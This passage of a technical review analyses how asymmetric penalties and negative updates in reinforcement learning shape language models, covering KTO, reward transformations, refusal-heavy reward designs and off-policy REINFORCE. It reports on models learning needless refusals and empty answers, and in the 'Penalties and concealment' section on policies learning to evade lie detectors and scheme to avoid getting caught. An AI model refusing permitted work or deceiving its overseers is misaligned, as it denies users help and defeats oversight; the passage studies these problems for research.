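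By default, KTO sets both λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, and λ_U, the weight on undesirable ones, to 1, so it is not loss-averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, λ_D would be 10 to 15 times λ_U. With this correction, a Llama 7B model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after 90% of its desirable examples were removed.

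They tested other ratios on a 7-billion-parameter model, with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. These are its scores on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and mixed reasoning (BBH):

| λ_U/λ_D | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 2 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
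| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

A ratio of 2, close to the human median, lowered the BBH score by 22 points compared with equal weights. Doubling the weight on desirable examples also lowered scores, especially in mathematics. Equal weights did best on three of the four benchmarks, which gives little support to the upper part of the recommended range. Removing the reference point also lowered scores on both GSM8K and BBH by about 4 points, and replacing the sigmoid with a straight line reduced the BBH score to 6.1.

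These benchmarks are a poor test of loss aversion because none of them penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting undesirable examples more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding the worst responses matters more than producing the best ones.

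## Do heavier penalties make a model safer or only more cautious?

Testing whether a heavier penalty prevents harm requires changing the penalty on harmful responses and measuring both harm and helpfulness. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, using a function that makes the reward steeper for bad responses and flatter for good ones.

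### The Inada transformation

The function takes its shape from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much a person gains from more of a good such as bread: a great deal when they have almost none, and next to nothing when they have plenty. The Inada Reward Transformation treats a reward model's score in a similar way. If z is the distance between the score and a chosen threshold, the version that did best is

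u = log(1 + z) if z is above 0

u = m · z if z is 0 or below

where m is a penalty factor of 2. A few values show the effect:

| z | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Inada transformation | −12 | −4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 |

The log-sigmoid also flattens the top of the reward scale but leaves the bottom almost unchanged, whereas the Inada transformation doubles every gap between rewards at the bottom.

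The steeper bottom and the flatter top have different effects. Take the paracetamol prompt with two reward models, where the good answer, the refusal and the harmful answer score 1, −1 and 6 for helpfulness and 2, 3 and −2 for safety. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the safety score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. With β = 1, the best policies are:

| Change to the safety score | Total rewards | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
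|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 4 | 39.3% | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| Doubled penalty only | 3, 2, 2 | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Flattening only | 2.10, 0.39, 4 | 22.5% | 2.0% | 75.4% |
| Both | 2.10, 0.39, 2 | 64.8% | 5.8% | 29.4% |

The penalty reduces harmful answers. Flattening the safety reward makes refusals rarer relative to good answers, because a refusal's extra safety then adds little reward. But it also narrows the gap in safety reward between good answers and harmful ones.

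### The Gemma experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues started the policy and both reward models from Gemma 2B. They trained the policy for 20,000 steps with a policy-gradient method and a KL coefficient of 0.2, once on the plain sum of the two scores and once with the transformed harmlessness score. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then compared the two policies' responses on about 2,000 test prompts for each goal.

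When ties are excluded, the policy trained with the transformation won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the policy won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

The policy trained on transformed rewards was compared with a weak baseline, a policy trained on the plain sum. When asked how to check a surge protector, the baseline wrote that it wasn't sure it understood the question, added a smiley, and then gave several disclaimers about not being a doctor. The policy trained on transformed rewards suggested plugging the protector in to see whether it lights up. In examples like this one, the transformation was associated with less caution.

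Because the winning version changes both ends of the scale, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the changes separately. These are win rates against the plain sum, with the threshold at a raw harmlessness score of 0:

| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty doubled, top flattened | 75% | 52% |
| Top flattened only | 88% | 7% |
| Penalty doubled only | 65% | 60% |
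| Penalty tripled only | 25% | 61% |
| Penalty tripled, top flattened | 59% | 63% |

The paper concludes that the penalty matters more than the flattening. Two rows of the results table make that hard to accept, because they show the opposite of what the rewards should encourage. Flattening can only reduce what a policy gains by being extra harmless, so it should discourage evasive answers, but the policy trained with flattening alone was so evasive that it lost 93% of the decided comparisons on helpfulness. Tripling the penalty should have made harm rarer, but the resulting policy lost three-quarters of the decided comparisons on harmlessness.

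The pattern is no clearer in other settings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried four thresholds, each with and without flattening. Raising the penalty factor from 1 to 2 improved the harmlessness win rate in three of the eight cases, and raising it from 2 to 3 improved the rate in two. With the winning combination, moving the threshold from 0 to −1 lowered the win rate from 75% to 50%. Since comparisons don't determine where zero lies, a developer has no principled reason to prefer either threshold.

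Five of the search's runs on the test set serve as an accidental control. They use m = 1 and no flattening, so they differ from the plain sum only in subtracting the threshold from every harmlessness score or every helpfulness score. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy, and the learned baseline should absorb it. The five runs' harmlessness win rates were 47%, 47%, 66%, 67% and 75%. The run that reached 75% had 3 added to every helpfulness score and won 52% of the comparisons on helpfulness, exactly matching the headline result.

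A constant can disturb early training until the value model has learned it, but any effect of that disturbance would not show a benefit from penalising harm. The setting behind the main result was also the best of 24 on the validation data. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain the whole gain, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against penalties.

### Penalties on good answers

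A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a request is harmless and the model can answer it well, but the judge wrongly flags a share f of good answers. Each flagged answer receives the penalty k even though it is good, so by the break-even formula, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once f exceeds 1/(1 + k). At k = 19, the best policy refuses this harmless request if the judge flags more than 5% of good answers.

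Most requests carry some risk, and judges also miss bad answers. If an answer is bad with probability p and the judge catches a share d of bad answers, answering pays when

(1 − p) · f + p · d < 1/(1 + k)

With k = 19 and a perfect judge, the policy should accept up to a 5% risk of a bad answer. If the judge catches every bad answer but also flags 4% of good ones, the acceptable risk drops to about 1%. If it flags no good answers but misses half of the bad ones, the acceptable risk rises to 10%. A developer who picks k assuming a perfect judge may therefore get a policy that is too cautious or not cautious enough.

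As training makes harmful answers rarer, a larger share of the penalties falls on good answers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. When a third of the answers are harmful, as in the paracetamol example before training, about 8% of the penalties fall on good answers. When only 1% are harmful, more than 80% do. At that point, the penalty mostly trains the policy to avoid good answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

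A judge with a low average error rate can still make many errors on some topics. For example, a judge that flags 2% of good answers overall might flag 20% of good answers about drug doses, because these look dangerous. At k = 19, a policy that recognises the topic would get the most reward by refusing every question about doses, including the paracetamol one, and answering nearly everything else.

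GRPO partly protects against this. Suppose the judge flags 5% of good answers and k is 19, so that answering and refusing earn the same average reward. In a group of seven good answers and one refusal, the judge flags nothing 70% of the time, and the refusal then gets an advantage of −2.65. If the judge flags one answer, the refusal gets only +0.25, because the large penalty inflates the standard deviation. Averaged over all such groups, the refusal's advantage is about −1.8, so training discourages refusing.

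### A reward built to favour refusals

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, created an asymmetry on purpose. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer or refuse questions about images. Apart from small terms for length and repetition, their first reward looks only at the type of request and at whether the response contains a stock refusal phrase:

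| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

A 235-billion-parameter model judged the results, with access to the image and a reference answer. It counted behaviors such as needless refusals and generic replies as reward hacking. When training and testing used only clear-cut requests, the 2B model hacked the reward on 42.6% of them and the 32B model on 18.3%. Even at 32B, reinforcement learning made the response worse in 54.9% of cases. With ambiguous requests in both the training and test sets, the 2B model's reward-hacking rate rose to 48.1%.

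Yao and colleagues attribute excessive refusals to the asymmetry, but it is mild for clear-cut requests. Answering a risky request scores 6 points lower than refusing it, and refusing a harmless one scores 3 points lower than answering it. This is equivalent to k = 2, so refusing has the higher expected reward only if the policy's estimated probability that the request is risky is above one in three.

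The policy could also exploit the reward by giving short, empty answers. The reward gives 1.5 points to any response to a harmless request that isn't a refusal, whatever its content, and deducts 0.01 points per word. A useful 100-word answer loses 1 point, compared with 0.06 for an empty six-word answer. The hacking rate counts these empty answers along with needless refusals.

Yao and colleagues' second reward adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer. With it, the hacking rate on clear-cut requests fell to 25.5% at 2B and 11.9% at 32B. This reward also has smaller scores for refusing and answering, but their ratio is nearly the same, equivalent to k = 1.8, so most of the drop probably came from rewarding the content of the answer.

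The second reward also favours answering ambiguous requests, whereas the first favours refusing them. At 2B this made little difference. Including ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate by 5.1 points under the second reward and 5.5 under the first. At 4B the increase was 3.3 points under the second and 6.1 under the first, which fits the incentives better. With 320 clear-cut and 512 mixed test requests, differences of this size are uncertain.

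A third reward, meant to discourage invented details, penalises every content word that appears neither in the reference answer nor in a list of things visible in the image. This can produce many false alarms. An accurate answer to a harmless question might contain 20 content words, 8 of them in neither, and so lose 0.64 points, more than the 0.5 points it earned for answering. The third reward also gives points for naming items on the list, which a policy can do without using the image properly. Hacking rates were 2 to 3 points higher than under the second reward at all four model sizes.

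In a final stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point from most other responses, whatever the request. Hacking rates were 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase and the other seven lose a point, its advantage is +6 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. GRPO was safer here because it learned a bad reward more slowly, and it would presumably also be slower to learn a good reward that gives rare, large scores.

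### How dominant should safety be?

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, argue for a safety term that strictly dominates the reward. Their models handle requests that combine an image and a text, each harmless alone but possibly dangerous together, such as a photo of two cleaning products with the instruction to follow the labels. The model can answer, refuse, or ask what the user intends. The reward is

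1.0 · safety + 0.2 · helpfulness − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

where the last term slightly favours asking fewer questions. Cai and colleagues report that in early experiments with similar weights on safety and over-refusal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They give no figures for those runs.

The weights sound more lopsided than they are. A refusal of a harmless request still collects the full safety point, so the safety term doesn't distinguish it from a good answer. If a full answer counts as 1 for helpfulness and a refusal as 0, a wrong refusal costs 0.5 points and a wrong answer costs 0.8. Leaving clarifying questions aside, the weights translate into the penalty ratio as follows:

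| Weight on over-refusal | Cost of refusing a harmless request | Cost of answering a harmful one | Equivalent k | Refusing pays above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, equal to safety | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.3, as used | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 0, penalty removed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 20% |

With equal weights, the reward favors answering even when the request is more likely harmful than not. This could explain the unsafe compliance, but it does not obviously explain the oscillation. The "dominant" setting is a mild asymmetry, even milder than the one Yao and colleagues designed to cause refusals.

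Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B without the over-refusal penalty, which raised the equivalent k from 1.6 to 4, and kept the rest of the method the same. Refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal, rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. Unsafe outcomes in dialogues with a user who had harmful intentions also rose, from 15.8% to 18.0%. In this comparison, a more lopsided reward made the model more cautious without making it safer, although the paper gives only one result for each version.

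Changes that helped the model tell risky requests from harmless ones reduced both unsafe outcomes and over-refusal. The full method decides when to ask a clarifying question by combining the model's uncertainty with a learned estimate of risk. When it used uncertainty alone, unsafe outcomes rose to 30.8% and over-refusal to 31.9%. Without clarifying questions, the figures were 38.5% and 35.2%. No choice of k can replace the ability to distinguish risky requests from harmless ones, because the penalty only determines how the policy responds to the risk it detects.

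Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, reach a similar result by rewarding the model for recognising the threat. Their model first writes a short plan, hidden from the user, that labels the request as harmless, an attempt to bypass safeguards, or an attempt to extract confidential text. It then commits to an action and answers. The main part of the reward is:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
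|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

A policy that refuses everything can't collect the +2 on harmless requests by calling them attacks. (Taken alone, the table favours an unsafe answer over a safe one after a wrong plan, but separate terms for safety, leaks and helpfulness can offset this.)

Jampani and colleagues compared the table's reward with two others on Qwen2.5 3B. When only the answer was rewarded, the model became safer partly by refusing broadly, and it refused 15.6% of harmless requests. When scores for the plan and the answer were added together, it refused 11.0% of harmless requests, and 24.0% of attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded. With the table's reward, these rates fell to 2.0% and 11.6%, averaged over three runs. The test had 300 prompts of each kind. Safety and helpfulness improved together even though the penalty for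 an unsafe answer after a correct plan was no larger than the reward for a safe answer.

The findings for and against a dominant safety weight disagree less than their wording suggests. Cai and colleagues' preferred weights amount to a k below 2, and removing the counterweight did not make their model safer. Kim and colleagues and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also found that a safety reward with no penalty for refusing leads to refusals. Safe-completions and clarifying questions reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness by giving the policy a better option than refusing.

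### Penalties and concealment

A penalty falls only on misconduct that the judge detects, so it might teach a policy to avoid detection instead of misconduct. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends on what a system does and not on what it is thinking, and he considers nearly every reward used for language models behaviorist. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes expects the system to end up motivated to avoid getting caught, and eventually to pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

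He mainly discusses a future kind of AI that learns as brains do, but he extends the argument to language models whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining on text. For today's models, it is enough to make the narrower argument that training reinforces any bad responses the judge misses.

The effect of k on this problem is mixed. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 and a misleading one earns 2 if the judge misses it, because it pleases the judge more, but −k if the judge catches it. The judge catches half of the blatantly misleading answers and 5% of the careful ones. These are the average rewards:

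| k | Honest | Blatantly misleading | Carefully misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.65 |
| 19 | 1 | −8.5 | 0.95 |

At k = 1 and k = 5, the best strategy is to mislead carefully. Raising k widens the gap between careful and blatant deception, so a policy that already misleads has more reason to be careful about it. But a heavier penalty also lowers the reward for careful deception, and above k = 18 honesty wins. If d is the share of misleading answers that the judge catches, honesty wins when

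k > 1/d − 2

At d = 1% the penalty ratio has to exceed 98, and if the judge catches nothing, no penalty is large enough.

Better detection greatly reduces the penalty needed. If the judge catches 20% of the careful answers instead of 5%, honesty scores higher at any k above 3. The smaller penalty also leaves more room for false alarms. At k = 18, a policy scores higher by refusing harmless requests once the judge flags more than 5.3% of good answers, while at k = 3 the threshold is 25%. A developer who uses a heavy penalty to make up for weak detection therefore gets more over-refusal.

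Under GRPO, the penalty k sometimes has no effect on concealment. If all eight responses in a group are misleading and the judge catches seven, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever the value of k. Only a better judge, or an honest response in the group, would change what the policy learns.

There is some evidence that the detection rate matters in practice. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) compares policies trained with detectors of different quality. When the detector caught 95% of lies, GRPO produced an honest policy, and its responses got detector scores close to those of honest examples. When the detector caught 57%, GRPO produced a deceptive policy, and almost all of its responses passed the detector.

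A detector's catch rate measured before training can therefore badly overstate its catch rate afterward. The weaker detector caught more than half of the lies it was first measured on, but almost none of those the trained policy wrote. In the formula above, d has to be the catch rate for the misleading answers the policy learns to produce, and a developer doesn't know that rate in advance.

Using several different checks can catch more careful deception. If two independent checks each catch 20% of it, together they catch 36%, and the penalty ratio needed for honesty falls from 3 to about 0.8. False alarms also add up, so if each check flags 4% of good answers, together they flag nearly 8%. The gain shrinks if the same answers tend to get past both checks, and training against both would select for such answers.

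Another proposal is to improve the overseer along with the model. A person who isn't scheming oversees a first assistant, which then helps oversee a more capable one, and so on. In the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes agreed that this was a valid counterargument to part of his post and revised that part, though he rejects the proposal for other reasons. He compares the problem to raising a small child. Adults can easily stop the child from climbing Mount Everest, but to stop him from *wanting* to climb, they would have to keep him off every hill, tree and play structure. On this view, catching the worst acts is not enough if small, undetected ones keep earning rewards.

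These experiments don't show whether a larger k by itself leads to more concealment. Maura-Rivero and colleagues varied the penalty factor alone but did not measure concealment. The lie-detector comparison measured evasion across detectors of different quality, not across penalties. A direct test would train policies at several values of k with the same detector, then use a better detector, held out of training, to look for misconduct the first one missed.

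## Should training push harder on bad responses than on good ones?

A developer who wants training to push harder on bad responses than on good ones can lower the rewards for bad responses or enlarge the updates they cause. If the training method subtracts the group's average reward, only the second change makes the downward pushes larger in total than the upward ones. In a group of eight responses with two right answers (reward 1) and six wrong ones (reward 0), each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the upward and downward pushes each total 1.5. Lowering the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −5 makes every advantage six times as large but keeps the totals equal, and GRPO cancels the increase by dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying the negative advantages by 5 after the subtraction raises the downward total to 7.5 and leaves the upward total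 at 1.5.

When the policy learns from its own fresh samples and every response is simply right or wrong, even this imbalance doesn't change what training aims for. The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same goal. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same average update as rewards of 0 and −1. Multiplying the negative advantages by w only changes the size of the average step, by a factor of

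(1 − p) + w · p

where p is the policy's chance of being right on that prompt. With w = 5, steps become 1.4 times as large on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time and 4.6 times as large on one that it solves 90% of the time. A heavier weight on wrong answers thus shifts training towards prompts the policy mostly solves already.

Real training departs from this average because it uses a few noisy samples per prompt, and those samples often come from an older version of the policy.

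### How one update changes the other responses

In the paracetamol example, suppose that half of the good answers are short and half detailed, so the policy gives each of four responses 25% of the time. If the four shares are a softmax of four adjustable numbers, a sampled response with advantage A changes these numbers as follows:

sampled response: + A · (1 − its probability)

every other response: − A · (its own probability)

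These are the results of a single step of size 1:

| Update | Short good answer | Detailed good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reward the short answer (A = +1) | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Penalise the harmful answer (A = −1) | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 10.9% |

A positive update makes the sampled response more likely by taking probability from all other responses, including any other good answers. A negative update makes the sampled response less likely and spreads the freed probability over the rest.

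In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyse negative updates token by token and argue that they preserve the model's existing knowledge. When a token is penalised, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the alternatives the model already favours gain most. If a wrong solution contains a token to which the model gave a probability near 1, such as a routine piece of grammar, the factor (1 − its probability) keeps the penalty on it small. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates against that mistake also stop.

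But a negative update can also reduce diversity. Suppose the policy gives the short answer 85% of the time and the detailed answer, the refusal and the harmful answer 5% each. Penalising the harmful answer then raises the short answer's number by 0.85 and those of the other two by only 0.05. After rescaling, the short answer has 94.1%, while the detailed answer and the refusal have fallen to 2.5% each. The freed probability goes disproportionately to whatever the policy already favours. This does little damage when training uses fresh samples, because the policy rarely produces the harmful answer, but with old samples the same update can happen many times.

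### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested positive and negative updates separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition math problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. Right solutions received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. One run used only the right solutions and another only the wrong ones.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both. Pass@k at high k therefore shows whether the model still has several ways of approaching a problem.

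| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
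| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Penalizing wrong answers alone raised the model's pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO or GRPO did. Training on right answers alone gave the best pass@1 on AIME 2025 and AMC23, but its pass@k fell below the untrained model's at k = 4 on MATH, k = 8 on AMC23 and k = 16 on AIME.

The paper says that training on wrong answers improves on the untrained model at every k up to 256. But at k = 256, the table shows ties on MATH and AMC23 and a gain only on AIME 2025, of two problems out of 30. Preserving the untrained model's range of solutions is still an achievement, since PPO and GRPO lost some of it on MATH and AMC23.

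The last row shows Weighted-REINFORCE, the variant that Zhu and colleagues recommend. A right answer gets a reward of +0.1 and a wrong one gets −1. There is no baseline, so the reward directly sets the weight of the update. Weighted-REINFORCE is best or tied for best on MATH at every k up to 64 and on AIME at every k except 1. Zhu and colleagues report only this weight, so a different ratio might work better.

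Results differed for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its "thinking" mode switched off to see whether training could bring out the ability that the mode normally unlocks. Training on wrong answers reached 94.0% on MATH at k = 1 and 98.0% at k = 64, close to the thinking mode's 94.5% and 97.8%. GRPO did just as well, with 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

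### Why positive-only training loses diversity

Since positive-only and negative-only training have the same average update on fresh samples, the differences probably come from noise and from practical details such as making several updates per batch. Noise alone can remove diversity. Suppose a policy always answers a prompt correctly, half the time with the short good answer and half the time with the detailed one. Negative-only training makes no update because there are no wrong answers to penalise, and GRPO makes none because all the rewards are equal. Positive-only training reinforces whichever answer it samples. One step of size 1 on the short answer raises its share from 50% to 73%, so it is more likely to be sampled next time. The updates cancel out on average, but an individual run drifts towards one answer and then tends to stay there, because the other is rarely sampled again.

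Zhu and colleagues' measurements of the policy's entropy fit this account. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It fell quickly when they trained on right answers, stayed near its starting level when they trained on wrong ones, and was in between with PPO and GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of updates with negative-only training, but not with the weighted variant. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in larger runs. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive programming problems, keeping GRPO's positive updates fixed and scaling the negative ones up or down. Entropy collapsed when successes had extra weight. Weighting failures more heavily brought fast early gains, but later the reward fell, pass@100 dropped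 and ordinary GRPO caught up.

Decugis and colleagues trace the decline to the variety of failures. Correct programs for a problem have similar representations inside the network, while wrong ones differ in many ways. When training adds up the updates from these failures, they largely cancel, except for a shared component that suppresses text that isn't code. The change in the output layer's weights stayed concentrated in the direction of that component, whereas balanced training gradually moved beyond it. Their method adjusts the weighting during training according to the policy's entropy and success rate. At 7 billion parameters, it reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting did.

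Entropy also did not correlate with pass@100 across their runs, which casts doubt on its use as a measure of useful variety. A policy can have high entropy because it can produce several solutions or because it spreads probability over many possible next tokens when writing any one of them.

Pala and colleagues' method gives more of a response's advantage to the tokens that strongly affect the final answer. They applied it to correct responses only, to wrong ones only, or to both. On Qwen3 8B, average accuracy was 58.2%, 62.0% and 58.8% respectively, compared with 57.7% for plain GRPO. On the 4B model, applying it to correct responses alone did worse than plain GRPO (53.3% against 55.2%). The token weights were more uneven in the middle of wrong solutions than in the middle of correct ones, perhaps because an error occurs in a particular step while a correct derivation depends on all its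 steps. These results support aiming negative updates more precisely, but they don't test making those updates larger, because the method mainly redistributes a response's update among its tokens.

### Samples from an older policy

In large training runs, some machines often generate responses while other machines update the policy, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. Developers also reuse responses because generating and judging them is expensive. In both cases training is off-policy, meaning the responses come from a behaviour policy μ that differs from the policy π being trained.

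Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest possible method for such data. It raises

average over samples from μ of (r(y) − V) · log π(y)

where V is the baseline. On fresh samples the baseline affects only the noise. Off-policy it changes where training ends up. A low V puts more weight on good responses and a high V puts more on bad ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, V = 0 amounts to supervised training on the successes and V = 1 to learning from the failures alone.

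Arnal and colleagues prove that if V is below the average reward of the samples, V_μ, training to convergence on a fixed μ gives the policy

π_limit(y) = max(0, μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − τ) / (V_μ − V)

where τ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take samples with 30% short good answers, 20% detailed ones, 25% refusals and 25% harmful answers, scored 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their average reward is 0.25.

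| Baseline V | Short good answer | Detailed good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The samples themselves | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25, the average | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the baseline V rises, the policy keeps fewer kinds of response. When V reaches the average reward, the policy keeps only the response with the largest μ(y) · (r(y) − V), which here is the short answer. That response need not have the highest reward, since this product can be larger for a common mediocre answer than for a rare excellent one.

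When V is above the average, the outcome depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the samples. Suppose V = 1, so that only refusals and harmful answers cause updates, and suppose the policy already gives harmful answers 90% of the time. In an averaged step, direct penalties lower the harmful answer's number by 0.05, but penalties on refusals raise it by 0.225, because most of the probability taken from refusals goes to the policy's most likely response. Training on bad examples alone would therefore make this policy more harmful.

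Below the average, each full round of training raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged, and repeated rounds, each sampling from the last round's policy, reach the best response if V is low enough. A very low V makes progress slow. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline somewhat below the average, and report that experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks support this. (Decugis and colleagues list the method with a baseline *above* the average and count it among those that favour failures, which reverses the original.)

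Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ · log π(y) to the objective for every sample, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both point out that this term trains the policy to imitate the older version of itself that generated the samples. The method is therefore conservative partly because the term keeps the policy close to those samples, as a KL penalty would.

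An outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gives mixed support. With both methods trained off-policy, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 9 points higher on MATH500 but 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

### Tapering the negative updates

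In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that negative updates on old samples can lower log π(y) without limit. Cutting a wrong answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, and so does every further tenfold cut. With fresh samples, the pressure fades because the policy stops producing the answer, but a fixed dataset keeps including it, so training keeps changing weights that the network also uses for other text.

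Their method gives right answers their full weight and multiplies the push on wrong ones by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

If a wrong answer made up 25% of the samples and the policy now gives it 1% of the time, its weight falls to 0.04, so the push against it shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes rarer.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on primary-school mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem that the model had written before training. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its solutions lacked a readable final answer. PPO made little progress, and DPO did better but stayed well below the tapered method. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate than the tapered method, so the wrong solutions contained useful information that plain REINFORCE could not use without collapsing.

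They then varied the balance between right and wrong solutions. With rewards of +1 and −1, a share p of right solutions and a baseline c, the effective share of positive samples is

p · (1 − c) / (p · (1 − c) + (1 − p) · (1 + c))

If half the solutions are right and c is 0.7, each right solution has a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one a weight of 1.7, so the right solutions carry 15% of the total weight. Accuracy was highest when this effective share was about 10 to 20%, on both primary-school and competition problems, and dropped markedly when it was above 50%.

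A baseline equal to the average reward always gives an effective share of 50%. The best setting for tapered REINFORCE therefore has a baseline above the average, while Arnal and colleagues' theory requires one below it. The taper probably explains the difference, because it stops pushing down a bad response once that response has become unlikely. A training set can then safely consist mostly of mistakes, whereas without the taper the developer has to limit the total weight of negative samples to keep training stable. In one version, Le Roux and colleagues kept one right solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, accuracy on the primary-school problems reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

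GRPO can also become unbalanced when it trains on older samples. Its advantages sum to zero within a group, but a response's contribution to the loss also depends on its current log-probability. *ASymPO* (2026) describes how positive and negative responses can drift to different probability levels when generation and training run separately, so that positive and negative advantages of equal size no longer cancel.

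### Clipping the two sides differently

The clipping in PPO and GRPO, usually set at 20% in both directions, also limits updates on slightly old samples. If training keeps reusing the same data, many samples soon pass these limits, which is why PPO made little progress in Le Roux and colleagues' test.

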